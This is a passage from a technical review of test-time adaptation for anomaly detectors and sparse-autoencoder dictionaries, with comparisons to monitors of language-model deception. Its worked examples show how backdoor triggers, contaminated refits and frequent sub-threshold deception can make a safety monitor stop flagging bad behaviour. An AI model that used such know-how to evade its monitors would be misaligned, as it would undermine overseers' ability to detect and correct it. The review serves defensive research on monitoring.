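Ordinary adaptation improved the detector when the setting had changed but made it worse otherwise, while ATTA helped in both cases. The researchers tuned ATTA on the distorted images, so those results may be somewhat optimistic. Without retuning, ATTA raised AUROC from 87.6% to 92.1% on 60 real photographs of road hazards. When its mixed statistics were replaced with those of each image alone, AUROC fell to 86.3%, below the frozen detector's score.

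ATTA relies on the assumption that a new setting changes the statistics of the whole image, while an anomaly affects a limited group of pixels with clearly higher scores. A rock on a foggy road fits this assumption, but an animal that fills most of the frame might not. Its features would dominate the statistics, so ATTA could adapt to them as it would to fog.

The same distinction might help with a language model when a new topic affects a whole conversation and a lie affects only a few tokens. It would fail if the model deceived its user throughout, because the deception would look like part of the setting.

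### Separating a scanner's style from a patient's disease

*Selective Test-Time Adaptation for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection using Neural Implicit Representations* (Ambekar, Schnabel and Bereca, 2024) addresses a similar problem with brain scans. Its detectors learn to reconstruct healthy scans and use the reconstruction error to find disease. A new scanner changes the appearance of the whole image, so a detector may flag healthy tissue. A specialised clinic may have few healthy patients, so retraining the detector on the clinic's own scans could teach it to reconstruct the diseases it should find.

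Their method leaves the original detector unchanged. The detector first produces a healthy-looking reconstruction of each new scan. A small additional network then creates an image that combines the *content* of this reconstruction with the *style* of the new scan. Content is the features a standard image network finds at each location, and style is how strongly those features occur together, regardless of location. The anomaly score at each point is |x − x̂|, the absolute difference between the new scan x and the combined image x̂.

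The researchers trained the two detectors on healthy scans from one collection and tested them on another that contained 13 kinds of abnormality. Adaptation raised the average detection rate from 51% to 70% for one detector and from 39% to 73% for the other. The results varied widely, and some conditions had only one scan, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Adapting to each scan took about four minutes.

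This method assumes that disease appears as content and never as style. That is plausible for a lesion in one place, but a disease that subtly changed the texture of the whole brain could enter the combined image as style, shrinking the difference that should reveal it. The method also needs a good initial reconstruction. In one reported failure, the original detector reconstructed the patient's anatomy so poorly that the adapted version still could not detect the anomaly well.

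### Backdoors in the adaptation data

Adaptation can also introduce a new vulnerability. In *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed that someone who supplies unlabelled images can implant a backdoor, so that a chosen trigger makes the adapted network predict a chosen class. The supplier cannot attach false labels, but can add the trigger to images that already belong to the chosen class, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. The supplier does not need access to the original network.

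On Office, a collection of images in 31 classes, one kind of trigger succeeded 81.6% of the time after adaptation with the SHOT method. Accuracy on clean images was 85.0%, compared with 85.7% after adaptation on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem.

Their defence, DiffAdapt, adapts the network once and then adds random noise to each training image. There are two reasons to assign an image with the trigger to the chosen class, so noise tends to change its prediction less. DiffAdapt averages this change over all images with the same predicted class, weights those images by the average, and adapts the original network again. Images in a class whose predictions change unusually little therefore have less influence.

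On Office, this reduced the trigger's success from 81.6% to 15.4%, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and doubled the computation. On OfficeHome, a larger collection, it reduced the success of another kind of trigger only from 80.8% to 69.6%, and an older defence that removes suspicious neurons did slightly better.

Sheng's team tested classifiers that trained repeatedly on a whole collection of images. The team expects backdoors to be harder to implant through small updates on each batch. But if a safety detector also trained repeatedly on a whole collection of inputs, a supplier could try to tie the trigger to the "benign" class. The detector might then pass any harmful input that carried the trigger, but still catch the same input without it.

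## Learning only from inputs that look normal

A network that trains on every input in a batch also trains on any anomalies in it. A common safeguard is to train only on inputs that the current detector scores below its anomaly threshold. This excludes the anomalies the detector already recognises, but it can't correct the detector's mistakes, because the anomalies it misses are still used for training and the normal inputs it wrongly flags are left out.

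Suppose normal inputs centre on 0 and the detector flags inputs at a distance of 3 or more. An anomaly at 2.8 passes, so the detector learns it as normal. Harmless questions about a new topic lie at 4, so the detector flags them, never learns from them, and keeps flagging them.

Refitting on anomalies that the detector missed can also erase others that it used to flag. If a tenth of the accepted inputs are anomalies at 2.8 and the rest average 0, refitting the average moves the centre to 0.28. A different anomaly at 3.2, which the detector used to flag, is now only 2.92 from the centre and passes. The harmless topic is now 3.72 from the centre and still raises alarms.

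The filter does reduce contamination. If a fraction ε of the incoming data are anomalies, their share among the accepted inputs is

ε′ = ε(1 − TPR) / (ε(1 − TPR) + (1 − ε)(1 − FPR))

where TPR and FPR are the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. With 5% anomalies and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that catches 80% of anomalies reduces the share to about 1%. One that catches 40%, roughly what Shire and Kim's probes managed on the Aegis prompts, reduces it only to 3.1%. The anomalies that remain are also the ones that look most normal to the detector.

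### Following the trend

Kim, Park and Choo (2023), in *When Model Meets New Normals*, tried to solve the problem of the rejected new topic by adapting in two ways at once. Their method, later named M2N2, monitors streams of sensor readings with an autoencoder. It keeps a running estimate μ of the readings' average level:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · (average of the current window)

The autoencoder reconstructs the readings after subtracting μ, so a change in their overall level may not raise an alarm. Every reading updates μ, including those the detector flags, but the network's weights change only to reduce reconstruction error on readings the detector has judged normal.

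They tested each part separately on data from MSL, a Mars mission. The table gives AUROC and the F1 score, which is twice the number of anomalies caught divided by the sum of flags and anomalies. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Version | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.26 | 64.5% |
| Trend only | 0.22 | 79.9% |
| Weights only | 0.02 | 64.0% |
| Trend and weights | 0.44 | 80.1% |

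Updating the weights alone cut the F1 score to nearly zero by adding false alarms, not by hiding anomalies. In one run, the unadapted detector caught 5 of the 20 anomalous readings and raised 7 false alarms. After the weight updates, it caught 15 but raised 1,535 false alarms. The thresholds differed because the researchers reported a favourable one for each version. They suggest that the network had overfitted to readings from before the level changed. That fits the example of the harmless topic at 4, where a detector rejects the new normal data and keeps learning from the old.

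Tracking the trend let the filter accept new data, but it could also let anomalies through. For MSL, γ was 0.6 and each window held five readings. If a fault raised a sensor by 10 units and kept it there, the trend would absorb 4 units in the first window, leaving a deviation of 6. After five windows the deviation would be less than 1. A lasting fault would therefore soon look normal, though a brief one would still stand out. A γ close to 1 would slow both this absorption and the adaptation to harmless change.

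Results on WADI, a water distribution testbed, show how drift weakens the filter. Before adaptation, the detector flagged 63% of normal readings. Among the readings it accepted, 3.0% were anomalies, compared with 5.8% in the data as a whole. Learning only from the accepted readings would therefore have nearly halved the contamination, but it would have ignored most of the normal data. With M2N2 and a higher threshold, false alarms fell from 102,824 to 27,748, while the number of anomalies caught fell from 8,122 to 3,248. AUROC rose from 50% to 63% in these runs, so the ranking improved overall. Because the threshold also changed, the lost detections can't all be attributed to the update.

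M2N2 relies on most new readings being normal, which is not true of the Kyoto network traffic in *AnoShift*. On that traffic, M2N2 raised the autoencoder's AUROC for 2014–2015 from 21% to 42%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Searching among the alarms for mistakes

M2N2 never trains its weights on a flagged input, even though some flags are false alarms that would be useful to learn from. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, look for these. Their detector is also an autoencoder, and it starts with a trusted set of normal data that the network did not train on. The method works as follows:

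1. It sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the trusted set, for example 5%, scores above it. These high-scoring examples are known false alarms.
2. When a new input scores above the threshold, it measures how far the input's internal features are from those of the nearest known false alarm. The distance takes account of how the features normally vary together.
3. If the distance is small enough, it treats the new input as another false alarm and learns from it.
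4. It also learns from some accepted inputs, namely those whose features resemble trusted examples with middling scores.

CANDI leaves the original autoencoder unchanged and trains only two small modules. One adjusts the readings before they enter the autoencoder, and the other adjusts the reconstruction afterwards. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error on the selected inputs.

In the example, this could admit the harmless topic at 4 if it resembled a known false alarm. But an anomaly can also resemble one. For instance, if a deception probe often raises false alarms on fiction, a deceptive answer presented as fiction could resemble those examples.

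The selection let many anomalies through. On one server, SMD_1-8, CANDI selected 4,332 flagged inputs as likely false alarms, but 497 of them (11.5%) were real anomalies. That is about three times the share of anomalies in the test data. Counting the accepted inputs as well, CANDI learned 675 of the 943 anomalies as normal.

AUROC nevertheless rose from 71.9% to 86.7%. The benefit of learning the server's changed normal behaviour apparently outweighed the harm, at least for the overall ranking. The published results don't show how many of the 497 anomalies the detector still flagged after adapting, so it could have stopped flagging many of them even though AUROC improved.

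The researchers also tested the selection and the frozen network separately, with the threshold set at 5% of the trusted set. Without either, the method was the same as M2N2.

| Version | SWaT F1 | SMD_1-8 F1 | SMD_1-8 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.29 | 0.10 | 72% |
| Accepted inputs, all weights updated (M2N2) | 0.64 | 0.12 | 77% |
| CANDI's selection, all weights updated | 0.22 | 0.01 | 69% |
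| Accepted inputs, original network frozen | 0.64 | 0.15 | 83% |
| CANDI's selection, original network frozen | 0.62 | 0.21 | 87% |

On SWaT, a water treatment testbed that researchers attacked on purpose, and on data from one server, updating every weight to learn from suspected false alarms was worse than not adapting. Kim, Mok and colleagues explain that the updates distort the features the method uses to recognise false alarms, so its later selections become unreliable. On another server, however, the same version had the highest AUROC of all, 93%.

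The F1 of 0.01 probably reflects missed anomalies, unlike the collapse on MSL. A detector that flagged every input on SMD_1-8 would have an F1 of almost 0.08, so the one that scored 0.01 must have caught no more than roughly a fifth of the anomalies. The same arithmetic suggests that M2N2 caught at least three-quarters of them while raising nearly 12,000 flags, most of them false. These are inferences from the published scores, but they suggest that adaptation erases anomalies on a large scale when a detector learns from its own alarms and can change all its weights.

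CANDI's advantage was smaller on a broader benchmark of 200 datasets. Its average AUROC was 75%, compared with 74% for M2N2, and its F1 was 0.43, compared with 0.38.

### Pushing suspected anomalies away

Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, use the detector's most confident judgements in both directions. Their method, RTTAD, first trains an autoencoder on normal records. It then scores all the new records and selects those with the lowest and highest scores, estimating the cut-offs from the scores themselves. Leaving out a term that keeps the training varied, each selected record contributes

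s · (R + δD)

to the quantity that the update minimises. R is the record's reconstruction error, and D is the squared distance between its features and those of the three most similar known normal records. The weight δ balances the two. For a confident normal, s = 1, so the update reduces its error and pulls it towards the known normals. For a confident anomaly, s = −1, so the update increases both quantities. After each round, RTTAD adds the confident normals to its store of known ones and repeats the process.

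This makes anomalies easier to see when the detector is right, but strengthens the detector's mistakes when it is wrong. For example, a harmless topic with a very high score would be pushed further away instead of being ignored.

The tests used 15 datasets, most of them medical. To create a shift, the researchers grouped each dataset's normal records into clusters and trained only on part of the largest cluster. The other clusters served as new kinds of normal data. The table shows AUROC for the full method and for versions with one part removed, including results for thyroid patients and handwritten digits.

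| Version | Average of 15 | Thyroid | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 78.3% | 86.4% | 41.4% |
| Full RTTAD | 84.1% | 96.3% | 73.1% |
| Without retaining earlier normal patterns | 65.9% | 28.0% | 88.4% |
| Without the distance term D | 64.3% | 41.9% | 75.1% |

The last two versions still selected confident records, yet on average they did much worse than a detector that never adapted, so selection alone was not enough to make updating safe. On the thyroid data, adapting without the earlier normal patterns reversed a good ranking, so that most anomalies scored below most normal records. Neither version updated on every record, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse updating without any selection would have been.

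Huang and colleagues also checked, on four of the collections, how often RTTAD's confident judgements were right. On the digits, only 7% of the supposed anomalies were real in the first round, and none were in the next three. The method was pushing away normal records, although AUROC still improved. On recordings of fetal heart rates, a quarter of the records it confidently judged normal in the second round were anomalies. Anomalies make up at least 22% of that test data, so choosing records at random might have done about as well.

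### Asking people about a few examples

With human labels, a detector need not rely only on its own classifications to choose what it learns from. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a method that uses human labels only when the data appear to have changed, and only for the examples that best represent the change.

OWAD first converts the detector's outputs to a common scale based on their rank among old normal examples. It then runs a statistical test on the old and new outputs, pooling them, splitting the pool at random many times, and checking how often the two halves differ as much as the actual old and new outputs do. If this rarely happens, OWAD treats the data as having shifted.

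OWAD next looks for a small set of examples whose outputs reproduce the new distribution. It uses as many old examples as possible, because people have already checked those, and as few new ones. An analyst labels the new ones and removes any anomalies. The detector then trains on the remaining set by minimising

L′ = L + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²

L is the detector's usual training loss, and θᵢ and θ′ᵢ are the old and new values of weight i. Ωᵢ is large if that weight strongly affects the outputs on old examples that still represent normal behaviour. The penalty therefore protects knowledge that is still valid and lets the rest change. New examples enter the training data only after an analyst checks them, so an anomaly can contaminate the update only if the analyst mislabels it.

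Han and colleagues tested OWAD on network traffic, supercomputer logs and records of computer logins. They judged that it was enough to label 10% of the new network traffic, 30% of the new log entries and 5% of the new login records. For the network traffic, this meant labelling 5,000 connections a year. Many log entries were identical, so fewer than a thousand needed labels at the first update.

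The test on the logs counted false alarms and missed anomalies after that first update. Each updating method could use labels for up to 30% of the new data.

| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 |
| UNLEARN (learns from its labelled errors) | 3,350 | 105 |
| TRANSCENDENT (retrains on the least typical inputs) | 1,508 | 552 |
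| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 |

These counts measure erasure more directly than any of the AUROC or F1 results. All five rows use the same test data, so TRANSCENDENT's update must have made the detector miss at least 417 anomalies that it had originally flagged. The share of the roughly 3,800 anomalies that it missed rose from under 4% to about 15%. An operator who looked only at false alarms would have rated TRANSCENDENT almost equal to OWAD.

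TRANSCENDENT also removed labelled anomalies before retraining, so the cause was probably not contamination. Correct labels can still shift a detector's boundary in the wrong place, as in the earlier example of evasive answers and legal advice. (Han's team had to adapt TRANSCENDENT from a different kind of classifier, so this is not a fair test of its original use.)

They also tried OWAD on the control systems of a Chinese power grid. After an update in week 9, false alarms in week 18 fell from 1,678 to 154 on one device and from 3,103 to 98 on another. For one device, an operator needed about half an hour to label about 200 log entries. But nobody knew which log entries were true anomalies, so the trial could not show whether the update made the detector miss any.

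### Replacing the labels with the detector's guesses

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) keeps much of OWAD's procedure but replaces the analyst's labels with *pseudo-labels*, which a model assigns. The method first trains an autoencoder on labelled examples of both normal traffic and attacks, so that normal connections get similar features and attacks get features that differ from those of normal connections.

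The method measures how similar each training example is to the average normal example and fits two bell curves to these similarities, one for normal traffic and one for attacks. A new connection gets the label of whichever curve makes its similarity more likely. The method does this for features from the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and uses whichever set has curves that are further apart.

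To limit forgetting, the old network acts as a teacher for the new one. If the teacher gives two connections similar features, training encourages the new network to do the same.

On three collections of network traffic, the method's F1 was up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. This doesn't show that pseudo-labels are better than human ones, because Mousavipour and colleagues gave their detector labelled attacks from the start, OWAD's detectors learned from normal data alone, and the two methods update their networks differently. The comparison does suggest that starting with plenty of labelled attacks can reduce the need for labels later.

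The circularity remains because the two curves come from old data. A new kind of attack that resembles old normal traffic is labelled normal, and the next network learns to treat it as normal. Choosing the half of the autoencoder that best separated old attacks does not help if neither half can distinguish the new attack from normal traffic. In OWAD, an analyst could catch the mislabelling if the attack were among the examples selected for labelling.

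### How hard the tests were

The shifts in RTTAD's tests are synthetic, created by dividing existing records into clusters. The other studies used real recordings that changed over time, but M2N2 and CANDI chose several machines for their pronounced shifts, where adaptation can improve detection more. On credit card transactions, where little had changed, M2N2 left AUROC unchanged at 94.3%.

In the main experiments, anomalies made up 0.2% to 12% of the test data for M2N2 and 3% to 12% for CANDI. They made up 1% to 36% of RTTAD's collections. The share was far higher in M2N2's separate test on the Kyoto traffic. A lower share, as on a public chatbot, would reduce contamination but make each erasure harder to notice.

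Some of the anomalies were fairly obvious. In plots by Kim, Park and Choo, the attacks on SWaT are separate from both the old and the new normal data, so a detector can learn the new data without getting much worse at flagging the attacks.

The same plots show anomalies mixed in with the new normal data for MSL, one server and two series from Yahoo. M2N2 improved AUROC on all of them, from 80.5% to 84.5% on the server and from 36.7% to 97.1% on one of the Yahoo series. This is the best evidence in these studies that adaptation can work when anomalies resemble the new normal data. However, the researchers describe these as contextual anomalies, whose values are ordinary but differ sharply from the readings just before them, and M2N2 relies on that difference. An anomaly that also matched the recent readings would be harder to detect, and none of the five studies varied how closely anomalies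 resembled the new normal data while keeping the shift the same.

None of them used a language model's activations either. If a model told an occasional blatant lie, the detector would flag the lie and leave it out of the update, as in the easier cases. A model that misled its users mildly and often, with scores just below the threshold, would be more like the anomaly at 2.8, and each update would train the detector to accept slightly worse behavior.

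## Refitting a dictionary of features

Refitting a dictionary only improves its description of new activations, and the dictionary doesn't classify inputs as normal or anomalous. Refitting can still erase anomalies, because some monitors raise an alarm when the dictionary describes an input badly, and a refitted dictionary may describe an anomalous input well.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The *encoder* reads an activation h and computes how strongly each feature is present, which gives a long list z that is mostly zeros. The *decoder* rebuilds the activation from that list:

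ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant vector. A *transcoder* works the same way, except that it takes the input to one part of the model and reconstructs that part's output. An operator can refit the encoder, the decoder or both, and monitors differ in which of these they depend on.

### Monitors that use a dictionary

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built two such monitors, which learned what is normal from about 206,000 safe examples per model. The first groups safe examples with similar feature activations into clusters and scores a new response by how far its features lie from the average of the nearest cluster. The second slightly adjusts the dictionary for each cluster and measures the reconstruction error.

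On five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 85.6% to 93.7% for the first monitor and from 89.6% to 91.9% for the second. The anomalies were harmful requests, hateful text and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training).

The first monitor's AUROC fell to between 26.5% and 75.0%, depending on the model, when the harmless test data included two kinds of text that were absent from the safe examples. Chen's team used labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones to rescale the scores within each cluster. This raised AUROC to at least 96.2% without changing the dictionary. An operator without labels might refit the dictionary instead.

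### Rotating the dictionary towards new data

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a quick way to do this. Their method, GAE, starts from the observation that activations are large in a few directions and small in most others. To find the large ones, it computes the matrix

M = average of hhᵀ

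over a set of activations. The r leading eigenvectors of M are the directions in which the activations have the largest average squared size, and together they span the *active subspace*.

A dictionary learned from old data covers the old active subspace. New data may have a different one. Let Π_OOD be the projection onto the active subspace of the new data (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), and let Π_dec be the projection onto the r main directions of the decoder. The *faithfulness gap* is the distance between them:

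Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are perpendicular, which is 11.3 for r = 64. For a GPT-2 transcoder, Lim's team measured a gap of 5.9 on text like its training data, 6.2 on newer web text and 9.8 on financial filings.

The gap Δ limits how well the old subspace can represent new activations. Lim and colleagues prove that the old subspace's squared error exceeds that of the best subspace of the same rank by at least c₁Δ² and at most c₂Δ². Here c₁ is half the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M for the new data, and c₂ is half the difference between the largest and the smallest.

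GAE closes most of the gap in two steps:

1. It rotates the dictionary so that its main directions lie in the new active subspace. Among all such rotations, it chooses the one that changes the dictionary least.
2. It refits the decoder by regression, so that Wz + b comes close to the new activations. Penalties discourage feature directions from leaving the new subspace or straying far from the rotated dictionary.

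GAE keeps the encoder frozen, so a given activation produces the same features at the same strengths as before. It moves the dictionary towards the new activations, whereas realignment for probes moves the new activations back towards the old ones.

### Tests on three language models

Lim's team measured how much worse a model predicts the next token when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the model's real activations. This is the change in *cross-entropy*, and 0 means the reconstruction preserves everything that matters for the prediction. The table gives results on examples from *HaluEval* (2023), a collection for studying hallucination, which is when a language model states something false or unsupported.

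| Dictionary | Unadapted | Fine-tuned on new data | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.0473 | 0.0105 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B transcoder | 0.0354 | 0.0280 | 0.0276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B sparse autoencoder | 0.0652 | 0.0609 | 0.0602 |

GAE needed only 2,048 unlabelled activations to refit the decoder. On Llama, the refit took about 30 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost five and a half hours.

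The loss fell by 97% for GPT-2, but by only 22% for Pythia and 8% for Llama. The GPT-2 figure depends on the sample. With 4,096 activations instead of 2,048, the change in cross-entropy was 0.0121, and with 8,192 it was 0.0018.

Closing the faithfulness gap did not by itself make the dictionary more useful. Lim and colleagues also removed the 32 most important features and measured how far the predicted token's score dropped, as a fraction of the drop from removing all features. A larger fraction means the dictionary has identified features the model relies on. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, the fraction was 0.74 before adaptation. Rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the fraction fell to 0.44. Both steps together left a gap of 1.59 and raised the fraction to 0.96.

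All of these tests measure faithfulness, or how well the dictionary captures what the model is computing. None tests whether a monitor that uses the dictionary can still detect anomalies, and the HaluEval result shows why the two can conflict. Lim's team describe the HaluEval data as prompts that induce hallucination, while *HaluEval* itself describes a collection of generated and human-annotated hallucinated samples for testing whether models recognise hallucinations. Under either description, GPT-2 may not have been hallucinating when the researchers recorded its activations. But a hallucination monitor might need to flag these inputs, and GAE fitted the dictionary to them, so the best result in the table could be a warning sign for such a monitor.

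### What the refit would do to a monitor

Lim and colleagues did not run any monitors, so the consequences below are derivations from how GAE works and not experimental findings.

The refit would not change the output of a monitor that uses only feature activations, because the encoder is frozen and every activation gets the same z, score and flag as before. The refit therefore can't erase anomalies for a monitor like the first one Chen's team built, but it also can't remove that monitor's false alarms on new topics.

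A monitor based on reconstruction error could stop flagging anomalies after refitting. Suppose normal activations have a mean of 0 and vary in two directions, with variances of 4 and 1. Anomalies have the same variation plus a shift of 5 in a third direction. The operator keeps a subspace of rank 2 and scores each input by its squared distance from that subspace. A subspace fitted to clean data contains both normal directions, so normal inputs score 0 and anomalies score 25.

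Now the operator refits the subspace to data with a contamination share of ε. The average squared sizes in the three directions are

4, 1 and 25ε

The refit keeps the two largest. The anomaly direction therefore replaces the second normal direction once 25ε exceeds 1, which happens above a contamination share of 4%, or about 82 activations in a sample of 2,048. (If the anomalies had no normal variation and lay only in the third direction, 79 would be enough.)

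| Subspace | Average score, normal inputs | Average score, anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to clean data | 0 | 25 |
| Refitted, contamination just below 4% | 0 | 25 |
| Refitted, contamination just above 4% | 1 | 1 |

Above 4%, normal inputs and anomalies differ only in the third direction, which no longer affects the score. AUROC falls from 100% to 50%, and no threshold can separate the two. The faithfulness gap is √2 before this refit, and closing it hides the anomalies.

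An anomaly direction enters the subspace when εa² exceeds the smallest average squared size that the subspace retains, where ε is the anomalies' share of the data and a is the size of the shift. The most conspicuous anomalies are therefore the easiest to absorb, and a shift of 10 requires a share of only 1%. A higher rank also makes absorption easier, because the subspace then retains directions with less normal variation. Spreading the anomalies over several directions makes absorption harder, as it does masking. If they were spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, the necessary share would rise to 40%.

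A 4% share would be high for deception on a large public service. But 82 activations is not many. If the operator recorded one activation per token, all 82 could come from one short paragraph.

### How the frozen encoder limits the damage

The example scores inputs by their distance from a subspace. A real dictionary has to reconstruct each activation from z, which makes anomalies somewhat harder to erase. If the old features respond to anomalies exactly as they do to normal inputs, the decoder cannot shift only the anomalies' reconstructions in the third direction. It can only change the constant b, which shifts every reconstruction by the same amount. At a contamination share of 5%, that would reduce an anomaly's error from 25 to only about 22.6.

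The protection can fail even when the contamination share is below the 4% limit if an old feature responds to the anomalies, because the regression can then give that feature a component in the third direction. Suppose the feature has a strength of 5 on every anomaly and 0 on every normal input, and initially has no component in that direction. With the penalties that Lim's team chose for the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, the refit would reduce an anomaly's error from 25 to about 7 at a contamination share of 1%. The exact figure depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary in this example.

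However, the feature that lets the decoder rebuild the anomalies also distinguishes them from normal inputs, because the decoder can treat two inputs differently only if their features differ. An anomaly that disappears from the reconstruction error when the decoder is retrained must still be detectable in the feature activations, although a monitor would have to track the right features. Retraining the encoder as well would remove this guarantee.

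### When feature directions change

A monitor that relies on what features mean could be misled even without contamination. In the subspace example, suppose the dictionary has one feature for each of the two normal directions. After the rotation, the feature that reconstructed the second normal direction now points in the anomaly direction, although the same inputs still activate it.

This matters to an operator who interprets a feature by its effect on the model's output, or who subtracts its direction from the activations to suppress a behaviour, but not to one who interprets the feature by the inputs that activate it. Lim and colleagues warn that a feature's meaning or effect may change even if its activations don't.

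They measured such effects on GPT-2 by calculating how much a feature raises or lowers the scores of particular words. For one prompt where the next word was "American", the refit changed the combined effect of three features on nationality words, relative to unrelated words, from −0.55 to +1.39, reversing the features' apparent role.

In a broader test, Lim's team chose features for nationalities, first names and professions without looking at the adapted dictionary. The direction of the effect stayed the same in 92.8% to 96.1% of feature-prompt combinations. Most features for these everyday concepts therefore seem to keep their meaning, but nobody has repeated the test with features that track deception.

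### Reconstruction error after contaminated training

Evidence from industrial sensors suggests that, when training data is contaminated with anomalies, some reconstruction monitors stop flagging them much more easily than others. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) took records of staged attacks from the SWaT water treatment data and added them to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its original size. They then retrained each of their eleven detectors, three of which use reconstruction error.

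| Detector | F1 after clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components (a fixed linear subspace) | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Autoencoder for sequences of 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The first detector works like the subspace in the example, yet it hardly changed. Its subspace kept the directions that account for 90% of the variation in the training data. The attacks may have been too varied, or too small compared with normal variation, to add a new direction. The sequence autoencoder lost half of its F1 when the added attacks made up only 1% of the training data.

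Ozbek and colleagues reset every threshold on clean, labelled data after training, so an outdated threshold can't explain these losses. An operator without such data might do worse. The comparison suggests that retraining a whole sparse autoencoder could be riskier than GAE's linear refit, since a flexible network can learn to rebuild rare inputs that a small subspace leaves out. This is an inference from water plant data, and nobody has run the same comparison on a language model.

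### Adding new features beside the old ones

SAEBoost leaves the old dictionary intact and puts the new features in a separate one. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, first run the frozen dictionary on text from the new domain and record what it fails to reproduce:

e = h − ĥ

They then train a second, smaller sparse autoencoder to predict e from h. In use, the system adds the outputs of the two autoencoders. The second dictionary had 1,024 features, of which about five were active at a time, compared with about 50 in the original.

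The researchers compared this with fine-tuning the whole original dictionary on the new text. They measured *explained variance*, the share of the variation in activations that a dictionary reproduces. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the original dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance on general web text.

| New domain | Unadapted, new text | SAEBoost, new text | Fine-tuned, new text | Fine-tuned, general text |
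|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 51.5% |

Fine-tuning gave the best result on the new domain, but it raised the unexplained share on general text from 28% to about 50%. A monitor that uses reconstruction error would therefore raise many false alarms on inputs it used to handle well. With SAEBoost, the result on general text changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

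SAEBoost needs far more data than GAE. The researchers trained each new dictionary on a billion tokens and found that training on fewer than 100 million could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. In Lim and colleagues' HaluEval test, SAEBoost reduced the change in cross-entropy for the GPT-2 transcoder from 0.0473 to 0.0212, a smaller improvement than GAE's.

Koriagin and colleagues did not test anomaly detection either, but their design risks hiding anomalies from a reconstruction monitor. The monitor relies on the size of e, which the second dictionary learns to predict. If the new text contains anomalies, the second dictionary learns to predict the errors they produce, and they stop triggering alarms.

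The risk is easier to manage than with the other methods because an operator can still calculate the old error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and compare it with the error after adding the second dictionary. If an input's old error is high and its new one is low, the update has removed the alarm for that input. The operator can then look at the new features that reduced the error, such as the one Koriagin's team found for oxygen in chemical contexts, and decide whether they describe a harmless topic. Fine-tuning the original dictionary in place allows this comparison only if the operator has kept a copy of the original.

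### A stale dictionary or a changed model

A rise in reconstruction error may mean that the dictionary is out of date, or that the model now represents information in a way that is harder to describe. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two causes by comparing a frozen dictionary with a fine-tuned one. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation. As a control, they trained the same models on the same amount of real text.

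For each generation, they measured how much worse the dictionary performed on the model trained on its own output than on the control. If fine-tuning the dictionary closes that gap, the dictionary was out of date; otherwise, the model has changed in a way that refitting cannot correct for.

They also give a formula for a simplified, linear dictionary. The cost of staleness is

S = (error of the old dictionary) − (error of the best refitted dictionary)

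with both errors measured on the new activations. The difference between the frozen gap and the refitted gap equals S for the model trained on its own output minus S for the control. Comparing the two models therefore subtracts the staleness that any further training would cause.

The frozen dictionary got steadily worse on Pythia. On Gemma, it worsened slightly in an early layer and substantially in a late one. Fine-tuning the dictionaries removed most of the reconstruction gap for both models, which suggests that the frozen dictionaries were out of date.

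The models were still harmed. By the fifth generation, the Pythia model's perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 2.13 times the control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times the control's. A refitted dictionary can therefore describe a badly degraded model about as well as a healthy one.

Contamination can also look like staleness. In the subspace example with 5% anomalies, the old subspace has an average squared error of 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 over all inputs, and the refitted one has an error of 1. S is therefore 0.25, so the old subspace would appear to need updating even though the only change is the arrival of anomalies.

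Gupte and colleagues found another kind of damage that reconstruction error does not reveal. They trained probes to recognise properties such as a text's topic or language from the dictionary's features. On Pythia, probes that used all the features did about as well as on the control. Probes that used only the one, two or five most informative features did worse, and fine-tuning the dictionary did not fix this. The features still contained the information, but it was spread over more of them. On Gemma, they found no consistent loss of this kind after fine-tuning. They trained only one series of generations for each model, so the difference between the two models could be partly due to chance.

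Reconstruction can recover even if the individual features do not, because many sets of directions span the same subspace. Suppose one feature carries a signal of strength 1 and a second carries none. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but each feature now carries a signal of about 0.71. A deception monitor that uses only the first feature, with a threshold of 0.8, would no longer detect the signal, even if the refit used no contaminated data and reproduced every activation as well as before.

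## Comparing new inputs with a trusted set to find backdoors

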